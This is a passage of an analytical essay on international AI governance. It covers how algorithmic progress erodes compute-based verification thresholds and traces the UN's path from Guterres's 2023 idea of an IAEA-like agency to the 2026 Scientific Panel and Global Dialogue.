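A harder problem is deciding how much computing power is dangerous. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so a threshold of 8 kg works about as well now as it did fifty years ago. But better algorithms let AI developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some next year.

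When Belfield wrote, governments were settling on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> total operations per training run. He estimated that GPT-4 had used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and thought a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> would be possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, which nobody could hide. But he wrote that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly.

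Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By Belfield's figures, 10<sup>26</sup> operations is less than five times the computation used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

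How long the lower threshold would last depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that speed vary widely. Older research found that the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the factor at about six. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, puts it at 16 to 60 for later models catching up with an earlier one. A commenter on that paper objected that the range depends on a few models whose developers had used more computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

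If the needed computation falls by a factor *r* each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 / log *r* years. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fall below a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> after about 25 months at the threefold rate, 15 months at the sixfold rate and 7 months at the highest. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would extend the rules to more and smaller sites. Performing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days would take roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, drawing about 40 megawatts. For 10<sup>25</sup>, it would take roughly 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and a data centre of that size attracts little notice.

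The day after Kaplan's article appeared, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. One reply pointed out that because the disclosure referred to "most" models, Anthropic's strongest ones could have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that the implications depend on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities require. That correction is fair, but it helps only for a while, because the same progress will also reduce the computing power those abilities require. Another reply drew the narrower conclusion that covert projects are easier than planners had assumed, so an agreed pause could not last as long.

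The leading companies, at least, are not becoming harder to find. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Even if a single training run uses a modest amount of computing power, the experiments around it and serving customers use a lot. An agency could therefore choose which companies to inspect by their total computing power and then examine their models and research directly.

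Anthropic has started something similar without a treaty. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power. In October 2026 it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The arrangement resembles the IAEA's inspections more than a chip registry does, but it is voluntary and cannot find hidden developers.

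## What became of the proposed UN entity?

The UN had no AI agency in December 2026. Its member states had instead created a Scientific Panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss policy. Neither can inspect a company or a country. The main obstacle to an agency was that only governments could create one, which Guterres had pointed out before he raised the idea in the Security Council.

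### The idea and its first reception

On 12 June 2023, five weeks before the Council met, Guterres held a press conference about online disinformation. He said AI's own developers had declared it a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). His prepared remarks did not mention an AI agency, but he told reporters that he would be "favourable to the idea" of one inspired by the IAEA, according to Reuters' *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. He added that "only member states can create it", not the UN Secretariat, which he runs.

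AI executives had proposed such a body first. In May, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had said that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check that they met safety standards and track the use of computing power. Rishi Sunak supported the idea, Reuters reported.

By 18 July Guterres had made the proposal broader and vaguer. He now welcomed "calls from some Member States" for a new entity, and named ICAO and the IPCC as models alongside the IAEA. The Security Council's verbatim record gives the entity's purpose as "to support collective efforts to govern this extraordinary technology". The entity would spread AI's benefits, reduce its risks and run monitoring that states had agreed on. It would also gather expertise for governments that lacked it and support joint research on AI for sustainable development.

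Guterres was less specific than OpenAI had been in May. He did not say whom the entity would monitor, whether its staff could enter a data centre, or what would happen to a state or company that broke the rules.

None of the Council's fifteen members explicitly endorsed the new entity that morning. Cleverly, speaking for Britain, said his government would build on existing work in bodies such as UNESCO and the G20, but did not mention an agency. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework, and Gabon wanted a regulatory framework with "appropriate control mechanisms". An agency could have served either framework. China supported a central coordinating role for the UN but wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. The United Arab Emirates warned against "overly rigid rules".

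Russia objected. "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI," Polyanskiy said, and he also rejected imposing one country's rules on others. A supranational body can bind states to decisions they have not agreed to. Guterres had asked only for mechanisms that states agreed to, so Polyanskiy was partly opposing something nobody had proposed. But any body that administers monitoring does some oversight, and Russia could veto an attempt to create one through the Council.

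Brazil had preferred the General Assembly as the forum, and the Assembly later created both of the new bodies. No state has a veto there, which makes new bodies easier to create, but the Assembly cannot order states to open their laboratories to inspection.

### Why the Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

Guterres had promised the Council an expert board that would report on the options by the end of the year. He convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to its press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The members served in a personal capacity and included Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Council in July, and James Manyika of Google, one of the two chairs.

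Their terms of reference allowed them to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". The terms also required them to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which favoured a modest recommendation.

The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations. The Advisory Body proposed an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, and an exchange where organisations that write AI standards could compare them. To help poorer countries, it proposed a network of training centres, a global fund to pay for computing power and other needs, and a common framework for training data. It also recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six proposals.

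Much of the report concerns countries that had no part in governing AI. The Advisory Body found that, of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, such as the Bletchley Declaration, seven countries had joined all and 118 had joined none. A forum open to every state would directly help the excluded countries, while an inspectorate would do little for them.

The Advisory Body did not recommend an international AI agency at that time. Under the heading "An international AI agency?", it wrote that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". Even if someone made a convincing case, governments might still refuse to pay.

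In assessing the proposal, the Advisory Body mostly examined how well older institutions would fit AI. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, which states largely control, but AI is "an amorphous term" with applications everywhere. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither. It made a similar point about ICAO. Governments can easily tell civilian aircraft from military ones but cannot do the same with general-purpose AI. These are fair objections to copying the IAEA or ICAO, but the Advisory Body's section on them does not discuss inspecting computing power, which is the main reply to the claim that dangerous AI is easy to hide.

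The Advisory Body was more positive about the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but its members review one another's rules, and countries that ignore its standards damage their reputations. A similar body for AI could start without waiting for states to ratify a treaty. The pressure to comply might be weaker, though, because a bank loses business at once when foreign banks avoid it, while an AI developer with a large home market could manage for longer.

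The Advisory Body also gave three possible conditions for reconsidering an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, a company or a state
- signs of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, which the Advisory Body did not see in the systems of 2024

An agency created in those circumstances might set safety standards, monitor systems that could threaten peace, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. It might also promote cooperation on peaceful uses. This description is fuller than the one Guterres had given the Council.

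The Advisory Body partly admitted the obvious weakness of these conditions when it said that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late". Its own example of how controls can grow is discouraging, because limits on chemical weapons took 94 years to develop from the first Hague Convention in 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Advisory Body also gave nobody the job of declaring that a condition had been met. The scientific panel could commission research on the question, and member states would decide.

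### What governments agreed to create

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, the same month the Advisory Body published its report. In it, they committed to a scientific panel and a dialogue. Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the Compact "did not even mention an agency". The leaders asked the Secretary-General to propose an office that would use existing resources to coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

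Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, concludes that there is no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. He had argued for an international AI agency in 2021, so he was not predisposed to reject one. But he bases the claim on the Advisory Body's report, and he discloses that he was its principal researcher, so the two sources are not independent. The Compact is better evidence, because governments negotiated it and left the agency out.

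He also points to the UN's structure. It is an organisation of states and often resists giving companies a direct part in its work, but companies build nearly all of the most advanced AI. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, only "encourages the private sector to adhere to" the laws that apply to it, and an agency would need much more than encouragement. The OPCW reaches companies through national laws, but governments must agree to that first.

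The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325, according to the Panel's website. The same resolution, adopted without a vote, created the Global Dialogue. The Panel's forty members write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution covers only AI outside the military domain, so it excludes nuclear command and autonomous weapons, the two subjects on which Guterres had made specific requests in 2023.

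The United States did not block the resolution, but in the Security Council that September its representative rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Since the Panel is a group of scientists who write reports, this opposition suggests that Washington would oppose an inspectorate at least as strongly.

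The Panel met in person for the first time in Madrid in April 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, almost three years after Guterres's speech. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva the same month. The Advisory Body had wanted two sessions a year, one focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks, but states agreed to one a year. It had also hoped that governments would use the meetings to share information about serious AI incidents.

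In September, before the General Assembly's annual debate, the Panel released a short report on AI safety and the loss of human control (Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). Loss of control is the first of the Advisory Body's three conditions, so the Panel has at least begun to study the right question. But it has no regulatory power, and a company with alarming test results does not have to share them with the Panel.

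### Guterres's last proposals

On 22 September 2026 Guterres opened the debate with his final address to the General Assembly. "The danger is technology without accountability," he said. He asked the countries leading in AI to share information about emerging safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He also called for "the responsible pacing of AI" and for a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight (Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*).

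He compared the task with managing nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when rivals set up ways to reduce misunderstandings, control escalation and prevent catastrophe. In June 2023 he had made a different nuclear comparison, with the IAEA, an international organisation with inspectors. The Cold War arrangements he described were mostly between two rivals, and the best known, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, needed no inspectors. Such arrangements suit AI rather well because the United States and China lead the field and could start without waiting for nearly two hundred governments, but only if both want to.

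President Donald Trump's speech at the same Assembly was not encouraging. He said people should call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said. He also said that the United States would watch for risks while it encouraged development. A country that expects to win a race may still want a way to avoid accidents, but sharing safety information with a rival is harder to justify to voters if the winner takes everything. Slodkowski reported that Xi Jinping did not attend.

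On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop the framework within a year. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted the framework to be globally inclusive, which would rule out the agency of American allies that Belfield thinks more likely.

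The summit produced a Call to Action for governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

The next day Guterres gave the Security Council more detail. He wanted states to agree on baselines for the most advanced models, shared ways to test them and check the results, and matching safeguards, along with the independently overseen framework. He also wanted companies held accountable, arguing that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

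That list contains much of what an agency would do. Somebody would have to write the baselines, run or check the evaluations, and carry out the oversight. But neither Xinhua nor Reuters reported that Guterres had renewed his call for a new organisation. He told the Council to use the Panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, and neither has the power to verify what companies report. He may have concluded that states would accept the functions more easily if he didn't propose an institution to carry them out. If so, he put off the hardest question, which is whom states would trust to do the checking.

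### A retreat or a first stage?

| Function | What Guterres asked for in July 2023 | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Expertise that every government can draw on | The Scientific Panel, with a preliminary report and a brief on loss of control |
| Dialogue | A universal approach that includes companies and scientists | The Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026 |
| Capacity building | Help for countries to benefit from AI | General Assembly support, proposals for a training network and a fund, and the Bridgetown appeal |
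| Monitoring | Internationally agreed mechanisms that the entity would administer | No UN mechanism for monitoring advanced AI systems |
| Enforcement | Nothing explicit | None |

The outcome is clearly a retreat from Guterres's June 2023 remark. Inspection distinguishes the IAEA from a scientific committee, and governments have built nothing like it for AI. The outcome is closer to his July proposal, which named the IAEA, the IPCC and ICAO as models. The Panel is a reasonable counterpart to the IPCC, but no body yet holds governments to common standards on AI as ICAO does in aviation.

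There are good reasons to start with the science. The Advisory Body concluded from climate policy that states need a shared understanding of a problem before they will accept a common response. Jack Clark had told the Council in 2023 that "any failed approach will start with grand policy ideas" that measurement does not support. An agency founded that year would have had few reliable tests to apply, and might have written rules for models that soon became obsolete. Russia opposed oversight bodies but had asked for a scientific discussion, so a sceptical government could also accept the Panel.

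Governments and UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and states agreed on a framework climate treaty only four years later. Yet global emissions kept rising for decades, because governments that agreed on the science still disagreed about who should pay to act on it. AI policy could stall in the same way, with reports improving every year but no one obliged to act on them.

The Panel and the Dialogue were worth creating in either case, since an agency would need scientific advice and a place for governments to negotiate. However, they are a first stage only if a second follows, and states have not committed to one. The Advisory Body's conditions are not binding, and the United States voted against even the Panel's membership. Monitoring was the part of the 2023 proposal that went furthest beyond existing UN work, and on that part "retreat" is more accurate than "first stage" for now.

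Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, almost eleven months before the deadline he set in Bridgetown for the framework. As of 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor, so no incoming Secretary-General had taken a position on his proposal. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led the tenth straw poll with eleven members in favour and four against, but two of the four were permanent members with a veto (ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026)). Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, including one permanent member. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, had seven in favour and eight against, including three permanent members.
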